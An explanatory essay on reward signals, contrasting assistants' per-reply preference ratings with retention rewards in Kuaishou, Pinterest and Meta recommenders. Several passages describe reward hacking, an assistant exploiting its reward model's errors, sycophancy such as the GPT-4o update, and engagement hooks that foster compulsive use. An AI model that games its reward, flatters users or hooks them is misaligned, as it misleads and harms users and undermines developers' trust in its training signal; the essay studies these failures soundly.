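# Per-Response Ratings and Long-Term Retention as Reward Signals for AI Systems

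## Background: reward signals, satisfaction and compulsive use

A reward signal is the number that training pushes an AI system to increase. Recommender systems, which pick the videos or posts a person sees next, are often trained on whether people come back. AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn mostly from judgments of single replies. Critics often say that recommenders went from pleasing their users to encouraging compulsive use, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from the observation that many people seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms. Assistants might change in the same way, or the way developers reward them might prevent it. Telling which requires first knowing what a reward does to a system.

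### How a reward changes a system

Training on a reward is trial and error on a large scale. The system responds to a situation, for example with a list of videos or a written answer, and receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters so that actions with high rewards become more likely in similar situations and those with low rewards less likely. Over many rounds, the system's behaviour shifts toward whatever earns high rewards, so designers shape it mainly by choosing what the reward measures.

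Actions also have later effects, so the usual objective is a sum. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the aim is the behaviour with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At 0, only immediate reward counts. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

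*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, learns from retention, meaning whether, or how soon, a user comes back after a session ends. A session begins when someone opens the app and ends when they leave. The retention reward depends on the time until they open the app again, and the system is trained to shorten that time. This measurement is usually available only hours later and is not tied to any particular video.

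The typical reward signal for assistants is a comparison, in which a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise a few times and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single quick run-through before bed. If raters keep choosing the warm kind, training makes warm replies more common. Raters cannot read every reply, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and use its predictions as the reward. Preference training is now one of several stages, alongside training that rewards answers a program can check.

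### Why a measure pursued hard goes astray

People choose a measure because it correlates with something they care about and cannot measure directly. Optimizing the measure can weaken that correlation. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists several ways this can happen. Sometimes the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, for example, will get some players who play badly. In other cases, optimization pushes behaviour outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. These extreme failures are harder to anticipate, because the measure may work well under moderate optimization.

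Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true goal under some baseline behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy breaks that correlation and serves the true goal worse than the baseline did. In one example, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help to regulate a road full of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars move roughly as they would with human drivers, but training for speed alone does not reward them for continuing to move that way.

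*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a system has three possible replies to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% appeal unrelated to quality.

| Reply | How often at first | True quality | Spurious appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

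At first the average quality is 0.74, and the reward looks trustworthy because it ranks the better of the two common replies higher. If the system draws four replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises to 0.84. With the same reward and a hundred draws, average quality falls to 0.47, because reply C turns up at least once 87% of the time and has the highest reward whenever it does.

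Optimizing an imperfect measure does not always end that badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing too hard is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and in particular on how likely very large gaps are. In the toy example, the bad outcome depends on the existence of reply C. Changing the grader may not remove such replies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that humans, AI judges and automatic checkers all leave such a gap, because each reduces an aim with many aspects to a single score.

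### Satisfaction and compulsive use

Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction, which is the usual justification for training on it. This assumes that what people do reveals what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues question that assumption with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away but will keep eating as long as it is there. There is little such doubt if the bowl held salad, although the host sees a nearly empty bowl in both cases.

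They describe the conflict by splitting the person into an impulsive self, which reaches for the next chip, and a reflective self, which has some idea of how many chips would be enough. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This assumption is debatable, but without it or a similar one, we couldn't say that a person uses a product too much by their own standards.

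Satisfaction is the degree to which a product gives people what they want on reflection. Compulsive use is use that continues or grows even though the user, on reflection, wants less of it or gains less from it. Neither definition depends on how much someone uses the product. Someone who spends four hours a day working on a thesis with an assistant, and would choose to do so again, is a satisfied heavy user. Someone who uses it for fifteen minutes a night and keeps meaning to stop is closer to compulsive use. Engagement, meaning any measure of how much people use a product, cannot show which of them is satisfied, and judging compulsion by hours alone would wrongly rank the thesis writer as the more compulsive user.

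Compulsive use also differs from the harm caused by sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or in their interests. A flattering answer about a bad business plan can do all its harm in a single conversation. Sycophancy becomes relevant to compulsive use when the flattery also brings the user back.

### The feared slide

The worry about reward signals runs in three steps.

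1. Reward follows what pleases. People reopen an app they enjoy, and raters pick the reply they like.
2. What pleases is partly what hooks. A video that stops just before its ending is fun to watch and hard to leave.
3. Training finds the hook. Some of the system's behaviours will happen to be hooking ones, they will earn slightly more than the rest, and training will make them more common.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. Such a platform can still misread its data and serve content that users consume compulsively, like chips, as if it were content they value, like salad.

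The same sequence could occur with an assistant. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting answer and may well be true, but repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation. If the comfort also brings the user back to ask again, all three steps are present.

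Anyone who thinks that assistants won't come to encourage compulsive use has to identify which step fails for them. The first step looks hard to deny for any signal that depends on people's approval. The second is a fact about people more than about training. Most of the argument is therefore about the third step, and whether some feature of the reward prevents behavior that encourages compulsive use from earning extra reward.

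### Four ways in which reward signals differ

Short-term ratings of single messages by paid raters and long-term retention each combine several choices that developers can make separately, so the two are not simply opposites.

- **Horizon** is how far into the future the consequences counted in the reward reach.
- **Granularity** is the unit a reward is attached to: a message, a conversation, or a user's activity over a period.
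- **Rater identity** is who or what produces the signal: the user's behaviour, the user's explicit vote, a paid rater, or a model.
- **Rating standard** is what the rater is asked to judge, such as helpfulness, honesty or how engaging a reply is.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) use whether the user sends another message as a label for an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The label applies to a single chatbot message, comes from the user's behaviour, and covers only the next turn. Users aren't asked to judge anything, so the designers rely on the assumption that a reply means interest instead of a rating standard.

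Each of these properties can vary independently of the others. Irvine and colleagues also allow a stricter label, under which a message counts as engaging only if the user sends at least K more messages after it. Raising K lengthens the horizon without changing the unit or the rater. Their app also collects star ratings for single messages, which replace behaviour with an explicit vote on the same unit. A developer can ask a paid rater to pick the more engaging of two replies or the more honest one, which changes only the standard. To change the granularity, a developer can ask the user to rate the whole conversation instead of its last message. A developer can also combine a very long horizon with a very small unit, for example by scoring each message according to whether the user was still active a month later.

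| Signal | Horizon | Granularity | Rater identity | Rating standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reopens the app sooner (Cai and colleagues) | Many sessions | Session | User's behaviour | None; designers assume a quick return is good |
| User sends another message (Irvine and colleagues) | One turn | Message | User's behaviour | None; designers assume a reply means interest |
| User sends at least K more messages (Irvine and colleagues) | K turns | Message | User's behaviour | None; same assumption |
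| User gives a star rating (Irvine and colleagues) | Present reply | Message | User's explicit vote | Whatever the user has in mind |
| Rater prefers one of two replies (Lambert) | Present reply | Message | Paid rater | Set by instructions, such as helpfulness |

A reward's horizon depends on where the episode ends as well as on the discount factor γ. Lambert notes that preference training usually sets γ to 1, which weights later rewards as heavily as immediate ones. But the standard episode consists of one prompt and one reply, so there are no rewards after the reply to count.

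Raters can also consider long-term effects when a system is trained only on short-term reward. *MONA* (2025) proposes training a system on immediate reward alone, with an overseer adding approval for actions that seem likely to help later. Anderson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for assistants, in which each reply is scored on whether it keeps emotional support separate from endorsement, or helps the user live with an ambiguity instead of settling it too early. A grader can check these qualities in a single reply, but someone still has to show that they lead to better lives. In both schemes, the reward reflects a guess about the future and doesn't take into account what actually happens to the user later.

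### When a difference blocks the slide

A difference between two reward signals blocks the slide only if it removes all the extra reward that a hooking behaviour would otherwise earn. The extra reward is the reward for a reply that contains the behaviour minus the reward for the same reply without it.

An assistant might end an evening conversation with an intriguing question that the user thinks about overnight and returns to discuss at breakfast. A reward for early return would reinforce asking that question. A reward based on whether the user sent another message would not, because the user sent none that evening, so the shorter horizon avoids rewarding the hook in this case. But if the assistant asks the question halfway through the conversation, and the user both answers at once and returns sooner the next day, both signals reward it. Each hook therefore has to be tested separately,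 and one success does not show that a whole class of rewards avoids reinforcing hooks.

The test is strict, because a difference that only shrinks the extra reward fails it. Shrinking the reward may still help in practice, since developers commonly penalize a model for drifting far from its starting point, and a small extra reward may not outweigh that penalty. Even when a difference passes the test, a model may keep a habit of hooking users that it picked up from the human writing it first learned to imitate. Reducing the extra reward to zero doesn't push training to remove that habit, which happens only if the habit lowers the model's reward.

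## How recommenders are trained to bring users back

Rewarding a recommender for a user's return is harder than rewarding it for a click, which comes within seconds and can be traced to one video. By the time users return, they have seen many videos, and the data doesn't show which videos, if any, brought them back. Researchers call the problem of dividing a late reward among earlier actions credit assignment. Cai and colleagues compare it to Go, where the link between a single move and the final result is just as unclear.

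Early attempts combined the user's return with other rewards. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) scored each recommendation by a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling and the reciprocal of the time until the next visit, so a return after two hours added twice as much to the score as a return after four. The Kuaishou system of 2023 used return time as a separate reward signal and ran in a live app. Kuaishou has since launched a successor, but the older system is a useful case because its designers published nearly every setting.

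### From a request to a return

Kuaishou's app asks for videos in small batches, and each request is one step for the recommender. At each step it receives a description of the user's state:

- age, gender and location
- statistics on past behaviour
- the videos from the last three requests and what the user did with them
- the context of the request and the features of the candidate videos

The part of the system that learns from retention does not pick videos directly. Eight other models have already predicted how the user will respond to each candidate: how long they will watch, and how likely they are to give it a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment or a visit to the creator's page. The retention-trained part chooses eight weights, each between 0 and 4, and the score of video j is

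a₁xⱼ₁ + a₂xⱼ₂ + … + a₈xⱼ₈

where xⱼ₁ is the first model's prediction for that video and a₁ is the weight on it. The user sees the six videos with the highest scores, and the next request brings a new set of weights.

Suppose a comedy clip scores 0.9 for watch time and 0.1 for follows, while a cooking lesson scores 0.5 and 0.6. With a weight of 4 on watch time and 1 on follows, the clip ranks higher, with a total of 3.7 to the lesson's 2.6. Swapping the weights puts the lesson ahead, 2.9 to 1.3.

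When the user next opens the app, the system records T(sᵢ), the time between the last request of session i and the first request of the next session. The last request of the session receives this time as its reward, and every other request receives zero. The objective is to minimise

T(s₁) + γT(s₂) + γ²T(s₃) + …

or, written as a sum over sessions i, Σ γ^(i−1)·T(sᵢ).

The retention reward can only change how much weight the system gives each of its eight predictions. The system can learn, for example, that giving more weight to comments and less to long views tends to shorten the gap between visits for a certain kind of user at a certain moment. The reward can't favour a video for its cliffhanger, or any other hook, unless that hook affects at least one of the predictions.

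### How far ahead the reward looks

The reward at the last request of a session has to influence the choices made at the first. Cai and colleagues train a network called a critic to estimate the total discounted return time still to come after a given choice of weights. Training moves the critic's estimate at each request toward the reward at that request plus the estimate for the next one. The actual return time first affects the estimate for the last request, then the one before it, and eventually the estimate for the first. A second network, the actor, chooses the weights, and training shifts it toward choices for which the critic predicts shorter return times.

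With a discount factor of 0.95 per request, the return time after a fifty-request session would count at only about 8% of its full weight for the session's first request, and the return time after the next session at less than 1%. To avoid this, the designers set the discount factor to 1 within a session and apply 0.95 only between sessions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention*, also note that discounting can tilt a system toward immediate gains, and they train on undiscounted totals of click rate and return frequency instead.

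The weights 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the reward mainly covers roughly the next 20 sessions. The cutoff is gradual. The first 20 sessions carry 64% of the total weight, and a gap 60 sessions away still counts about 5% as much as the first. Twenty sessions take two days for someone who opens the app ten times a day and nearly three weeks for someone who opens it once a day. For the heaviest users, this retention reward is therefore a short-term measure that covers only a few days. If such a user tires of the app and deletes it after three months, the deletion barely lowers the reward for sessions in the first month.

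### Noise, bias and delay

Many things besides the videos affect when users return. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Kuaishou's successor system, reports that the average chance of a user returning the next day was about 70% in one week and about 81% in another. Comparing two groups in the same week removes most of that variation, but a system that learns from individual returns has to handle it.

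To reduce the noise, Cai and colleagues divide the actual return time by a predicted one. A separate model estimates the probability that the user will return within a threshold, which they set so that 60% of return times fall below it. If the threshold were ten hours and the probability 50%, the prediction would be five hours. A return after four hours would then give a value of 0.8. A return after thirty hours would give 6, but the designers cap the value at 3. The cap keeps unusually long absences from dominating training, and it also means that the system is penalized no more for a month's absence than for one three times the predicted length.

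Highly active users return quickly whatever they watch, and their data could bias training by outweighing everyone else's. The designers therefore train one actor for these users and another for the rest.

Delay causes two problems. First, by the time a user's return is recorded, the system has changed, so the record describes a choice made by an older version. Cai and colleagues add a correction meant to give such records less influence the further the current system has moved from the old one. Second, one reward per session gives the system little to learn from. They therefore add immediate rewards, reasoning that immediate feedback and quick returns tend to go together. One is the watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, and the other is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar user states.

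Kuaishou trained its recommender on watch time as well as retention. A second critic estimates the immediate rewards to come, and the actor minimises the predicted return time minus the predicted immediate reward, with a weight of 1.0 on each. The two terms may still differ in influence, because one is based on a ratio capped at 3 and the other on seconds of viewing, and Cai and colleagues do not report how much each contributes. A recommendation that keeps people watching tonight earns reward even if it has no effect on when they come back.

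### What the Kuaishou tests found

The first tests used simulated users built from a public dataset of short-video logs. One module predicts the user's reactions, another predicts whether the user leaves, and a third predicts on which of the next ten days they return.

| Method | Average days until return | Share returning the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search for good ranking weights | 2.036 | 58.7% |
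| Retention reward without the remedies, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Retention reward without the remedies, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full system | 1.892 | 61.8% |

With γ set to 0, the system still optimizes every request in a session for the user's next return, because the discount within a session stays at 1. Raising γ to 0.9 makes it count later returns as well, which shortens the average gap between sessions by about an hour and raises next-day returns by half a percentage point. The remedies for noise, bias and delay produce larger gains. The effect of γ may also be unreliable. When Xue and colleagues ran the full Kuaishou algorithm in a simulator with shifting user behaviour, its average return time varied by about 0.11 days between runs, nearly three times the difference in return time between the two values of γ.

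In the live test, one random group of users got the full system and another got the standard search. The difference in how often the two groups opened the app grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off at +0.450%. Daily users rose by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seventh-day retention by 0.063%. A test over 100 days can show whether a system trained to bring users back quickly loses them by the third month, but the reward itself carries almost no information about that for people who open the app many times a day.

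These gains look tiny. Cai and colleagues call them quite significant because, on short-video platforms, improvements of 0.01% in retention and 0.1% in daily users are statistically significant. Such small changes are detectable partly because the experiments include so many people. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, 0.45% amounts to one extra opening every three weeks. The totals are still large. *SWIM* (2026), a later Kuaishou paper, puts the app's daily users at over 400 million, and 0.2% of 400 million is 800,000 people. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a gain of 0.021% in weekly retention at Kuaishou and says that even 0.02% reflects millions of additional active users. But 0.02% of 400 million is 80,000, so the figure of millions makes sense only if it counts the same people again on many days.

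The live test also compared two complete methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding returns and how much from other differences, including the immediate rewards. The successor system improved seven-day retention by a further 0.0138% over this one in a two-week test with about 25 million active users a day.

### Pinterest rewards what predicts a return

Pinterest, where people browse and save image posts called Pins, avoids the credit assignment problem by finding behaviour within a session that predicts later returns and training its recommender on that behaviour. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that return signals themselves are too sparse, too late and too hard to trace to a recommendation.

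To find a reward signal, the researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict from a single day's behaviour which users would make this change. Given one user who did and one who did not, the model ranks the first as more likely to do so 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to screen possible reward signals, but far too inaccurate to forecast reliably which users will change.

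Clicking on Pins and dabbling in many topics at first correlated with more later activity, but the relationship reversed once the team controlled for how many Pins each person saw. Saving Pins, exploring a topic in depth and following a chain from one Pin to related ones (which Pinterest calls a "rabbit hole") still correlated with more later activity after this adjustment. People typically returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones.

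These correlations don't show that making sessions deeper brings people back. Someone with a free weekend both browses longer and returns sooner. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities raised the same problem. They expected any measure based on such correlations to be biased. Pinterest's case therefore depends on its experiments.

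The team defined three rewards:

- **Deeper sessions.** A recommended Pin earns credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, with less credit for later ones.
- **A penalty for quick exits.** The penalty applies when a user opens a Pin, drops it almost at once and does nothing of value afterwards.
- **New interests.** A Pin earns credit if the user engages with it and it is unlike all of their existing interests.

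Most of these enter the ranking as extra predictions. If p₁(x) to pₙ(x) are the predictions for Pin x, covering both immediate actions and the new rewards, the Pin's score is

s(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

The penalty has a negative weight. Engineers tune the weights with a separate search, rather than having a network learn them as Kuaishou does. They aim to improve retention-related measures without changing immediate engagement. To reward new interests, the team instead doubles the influence of such examples when training the ranking model.

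| Part of Pinterest | Reward | Successful sessions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home feed | Deeper sessions | +0.36% | Time in app +0.10%, weekly users +0.1% |
| Home feed | Quick-exit penalty | +0.16% | Time in app +0.35% |
| Home feed | New interests | +0.10% | Saves on the home feed +0.42% |
| Related Pins | Deeper sessions | +0.15% | Weekly users rose |
| Notifications | Deeper sessions | +0.14% | Weekly users about +0.11% |
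| Search | Deeper sessions | Not reported | Searches leading to an action +0.25% |

A "successful session" is one in which the user takes at least one action, such as saving, searching, opening a Pin or downloading, so it is weak evidence that the visit was worthwhile to them. But the last three rows give clearer evidence of the reward's effect than Kuaishou's live test does, because their control systems predicted only immediate engagement and their test systems added the new rewards.

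Pinterest's first penalty for quick exits counted any exit within one second as a bad sign. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less frequent users, and that the change was drawing activity away from other parts of the site. The team had screened this reward for its link to retention, but it could still drive some people away without this showing in the early averages. The useful threshold for less frequent users turned out to be half a second. A month-long test with separate thresholds for frequent and less frequent users showed positive trends in daily and weekly users for both groups.

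Retention thus influences Pinterest's system mainly through the engineers, who use long-term data to choose which behaviours to reward and by how much. The rewards in the table come from what the user does later on the same day. Goodhart's law applies to these behaviours too. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

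Pinterest has also tried a reward that measures users' returns more directly. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranking model that predicts whether a user will revisit a saved Pin, with labels covering up to the next seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95–1.42%.

### Meta's approach and the tests behind a launch

Meta has tried several ways to bring users back to Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization?* addresses credit assignment using the peak–end rule, a finding from psychology that people remember an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. The system identifies the most memorable moments of a session, trains a model to predict retention from them, and adds the predictions to the ranking score. In a long field experiment, daily users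 and sessions rose, a gain worth about $555 million a year in revenue by the paper's estimate.

Platforms can also ask users whether they expect to return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large Meta platform right after a video about how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Adding the answers to a model that predicts next-day returns raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding answers about whether the video was worth their time made no significant difference. A second model predicts the answer for people who never saw the survey. The ranking system promotes videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 and demotes those below 0.38. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, and reports of bad content fell by 1.36%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day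 returns and a two-week test cannot establish long-run value.

Retention can shape a product even when the reward doesn't include return visits. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking model trained on how well users say a video matches their interests. Meta judged each use of the model by whether it improved retention. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public page last updated in June 2026, lists some of the significant predictions behind the feed, including how long someone will watch and whether they will keep watching after opening a reel, but not when they will next visit. Someone who looked only at the training targets could miss how much retention matters to the decision to launch.

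Kuaishou's recent papers follow the same pattern. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) reports gains of over 0.10% in a seven-day retention measure and over 1.0% in time spent in the app. *SWIM* reports gains of 0.048% in the same retention measure and 0.351% in time spent after a seven-day test.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on daily users of social media takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of it. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and platforms usually extrapolate from the short ones. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

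## How assistants are trained on ratings of single responses

Kuaishou usually waits hours to learn whether a user returns after a session. An assistant's developer can get a judgment on a reply within minutes, because someone only has to read it.

### From comparisons to a score

Each comparison starts with a prompt, which includes any earlier messages in the conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, collected comparisons for an early model. Crowdworkers asked the model for help with tasks of their own choosing. At every turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with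 human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collected more comparisons per prompt by asking contractors to rank between four and nine replies at once, which gives up to 36 pairs.

The reward model then learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and one reply and outputs a number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

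P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability, and a score on its own doesn't measure how good a reply is.

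To fit the model, developers minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the comparisons. In the example, this loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B, so a choice to which the model gave a low probability changes it more. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the raters who supplied their training data. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

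The formula also gives the size of the extra reward that a hooking behaviour can earn. Suppose raters compare two replies, identical except that one ends with an intriguing question, and choose that one 55% of the time. An accurate reward model will score it higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If they choose it half the time, the extra reward is zero, even if the question would bring many users back the next morning.

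### From a score to a changed model

In the last stage the model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for replies differ. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

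Developers apply this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for the kinds of replies that raters have compared. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They then trained an assistant with one reward model and tracked its scores on both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant was exploiting that model's particular errors. As part of their remedy, they had crowdworkers compare replies from the latest assistants roughly once a week, then refitted the reward model with the new comparisons.

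The effect of the penalty on a small extra reward can be worked out exactly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the known solution, in which the best model under this objective produces each reply with probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

An extra reward of 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds of a reply by e^(0.2/β). Suppose the starting model ends one reply in eleven with an intriguing question, and the question adds 0.2 to the reward of an otherwise equally good reply. The share of replies ending this way rises from 9% to 11% with β at 1, and to 42% with β at 0.1. The penalty limits the effect of a small extra reward but doesn't cancel it. Actual training often stops well short of this solution, and the choice of β varies widely. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

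### Why nothing after the reply counts

The objective above contains no sum over later rewards, because the standard episode ends with the reply. Ouyang and colleagues call this set-up a bandit environment, after the slot machine, where each pull's payout is independent of the others. The next prompt is drawn at random from the dataset, regardless of the reply.

Multi-turn conversations fit the same structure. Lambert explains that developers commonly split a conversation into separate training prompts, one for each turn. When the model is trained on the third reply, the first two replies and the user's messages are fixed text. The user's second message may well be a reaction to the first reply, but the first reply isn't rewarded or penalized for it. Kuaishou uses a critic to carry the return time back to choices made at the start of the session, but a one-step problem has no later reward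 to carry back.

The reward can fail to reflect even problems that a user would discover seconds after the reply. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered by trying the addresses.

Early preference training optimised behaviour over many steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Although raters saw only short clips, the algorithm maximised the sum of predicted rewards over a whole run, so a movement could earn credit for what it made possible later. When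 researchers applied the method to language models, at first for narrower tasks such as summarising text, each episode became a single reply. Ouyang and colleagues used the same set-up to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow many kinds of instructions. Raters preferred the replies of the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. OpenAI announced ChatGPT in late 2022, saying it had used the same method with slightly different data collection. Anthropic's crowdworker study appeared in the same year as InstructGPT.

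One-step training excludes the user's later behaviour only if the reward model's labels also exclude it. A developer can train a reward model on anything recorded after a reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of Meta's models predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. The reinforcement learning is still the usual one-step kind, which improves a single reply to a fixed history. The team chose it to avoid the complexity of simulating whole conversations, not to protect users from a long horizon.

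Researchers have started to simulate conversations with users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), an assistant talks with a model that plays the user. Either the simulated user or a separate judge model rates every turn, and the assistant is trained to maximise the average rating over the conversation. An early reply can then earn reward by improving the ratings of later ones. The reward still covers only that conversation, and no real user decides whether to come back.

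### Votes without a pair

Someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has usually seen only one reply, so there is no pair of replies to put into the Bradley–Terry formula. The simplest solution is to train a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply to a given prompt gets a thumbs-up, and to use that probability as the reward. Nie and colleagues trained such classifiers on users' emoji reactions.

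The method that Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, KTO, needs no reward model. It takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each reply that received a vote, the algorithm calculates

d = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

which measures how much more likely the model has become to give that reply than it was at the start. It compares d with a reference point, the average of the same quantity over the model's replies in general. A thumbs-up pushes d above the reference point and a thumbs-down pushes it below. The push is strongest close to the reference point and fades further out, and separate weights for good and bad votes let developers correct for having many more of one than the other.

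To test KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair in existing preference data into one good and one bad example. Models with 1 to 30 billion parameters trained on these examples with KTO did as well as or better than models trained on the intact pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. This result is useful to any company with a popular product, because votes cost less to collect than comparisons and are more plentiful. But a single vote also depends on how hard the question was and how readily the user clicks, which comparisons control for by holding the prompt and the rater fixed.

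### What laboratories reward now

In 2022, most of the reward came from raters' comparisons, but it now also comes from several other sources. One of the largest is a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing the solution of a maths problem with the known one or by running tests on code. A program that checks only the final number gives no extra reward for ending the response with an intriguing question. Lambert describes how DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained first with a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems and later with a run that mixed such problems with rewards from preference models.

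For some models from 2026, developers train separate specialists, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 has nine specialists and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten. Splitting the training this way makes it harder to tell how much human preferences contribute to the final model.

Models have also taken over much of the raters' work. Lambert dates the change to the generation of GPT-4, the first models that could judge text consistently enough. A model can choose between two replies, as a paid rater would, or grade one reply against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. Developers also generate training data from a constitution, a written statement of how the assistant should behave. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere,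 write that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that human feedback still plays a central part.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the clearest public description of the mix of rewards used to train a widely used assistant. The company rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec (its written rules for model behaviour) and liked by users. It does not give the relative weights of these rewards, which shape the resulting model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI does not name return visits as a reward, although its list ends with "and so on".

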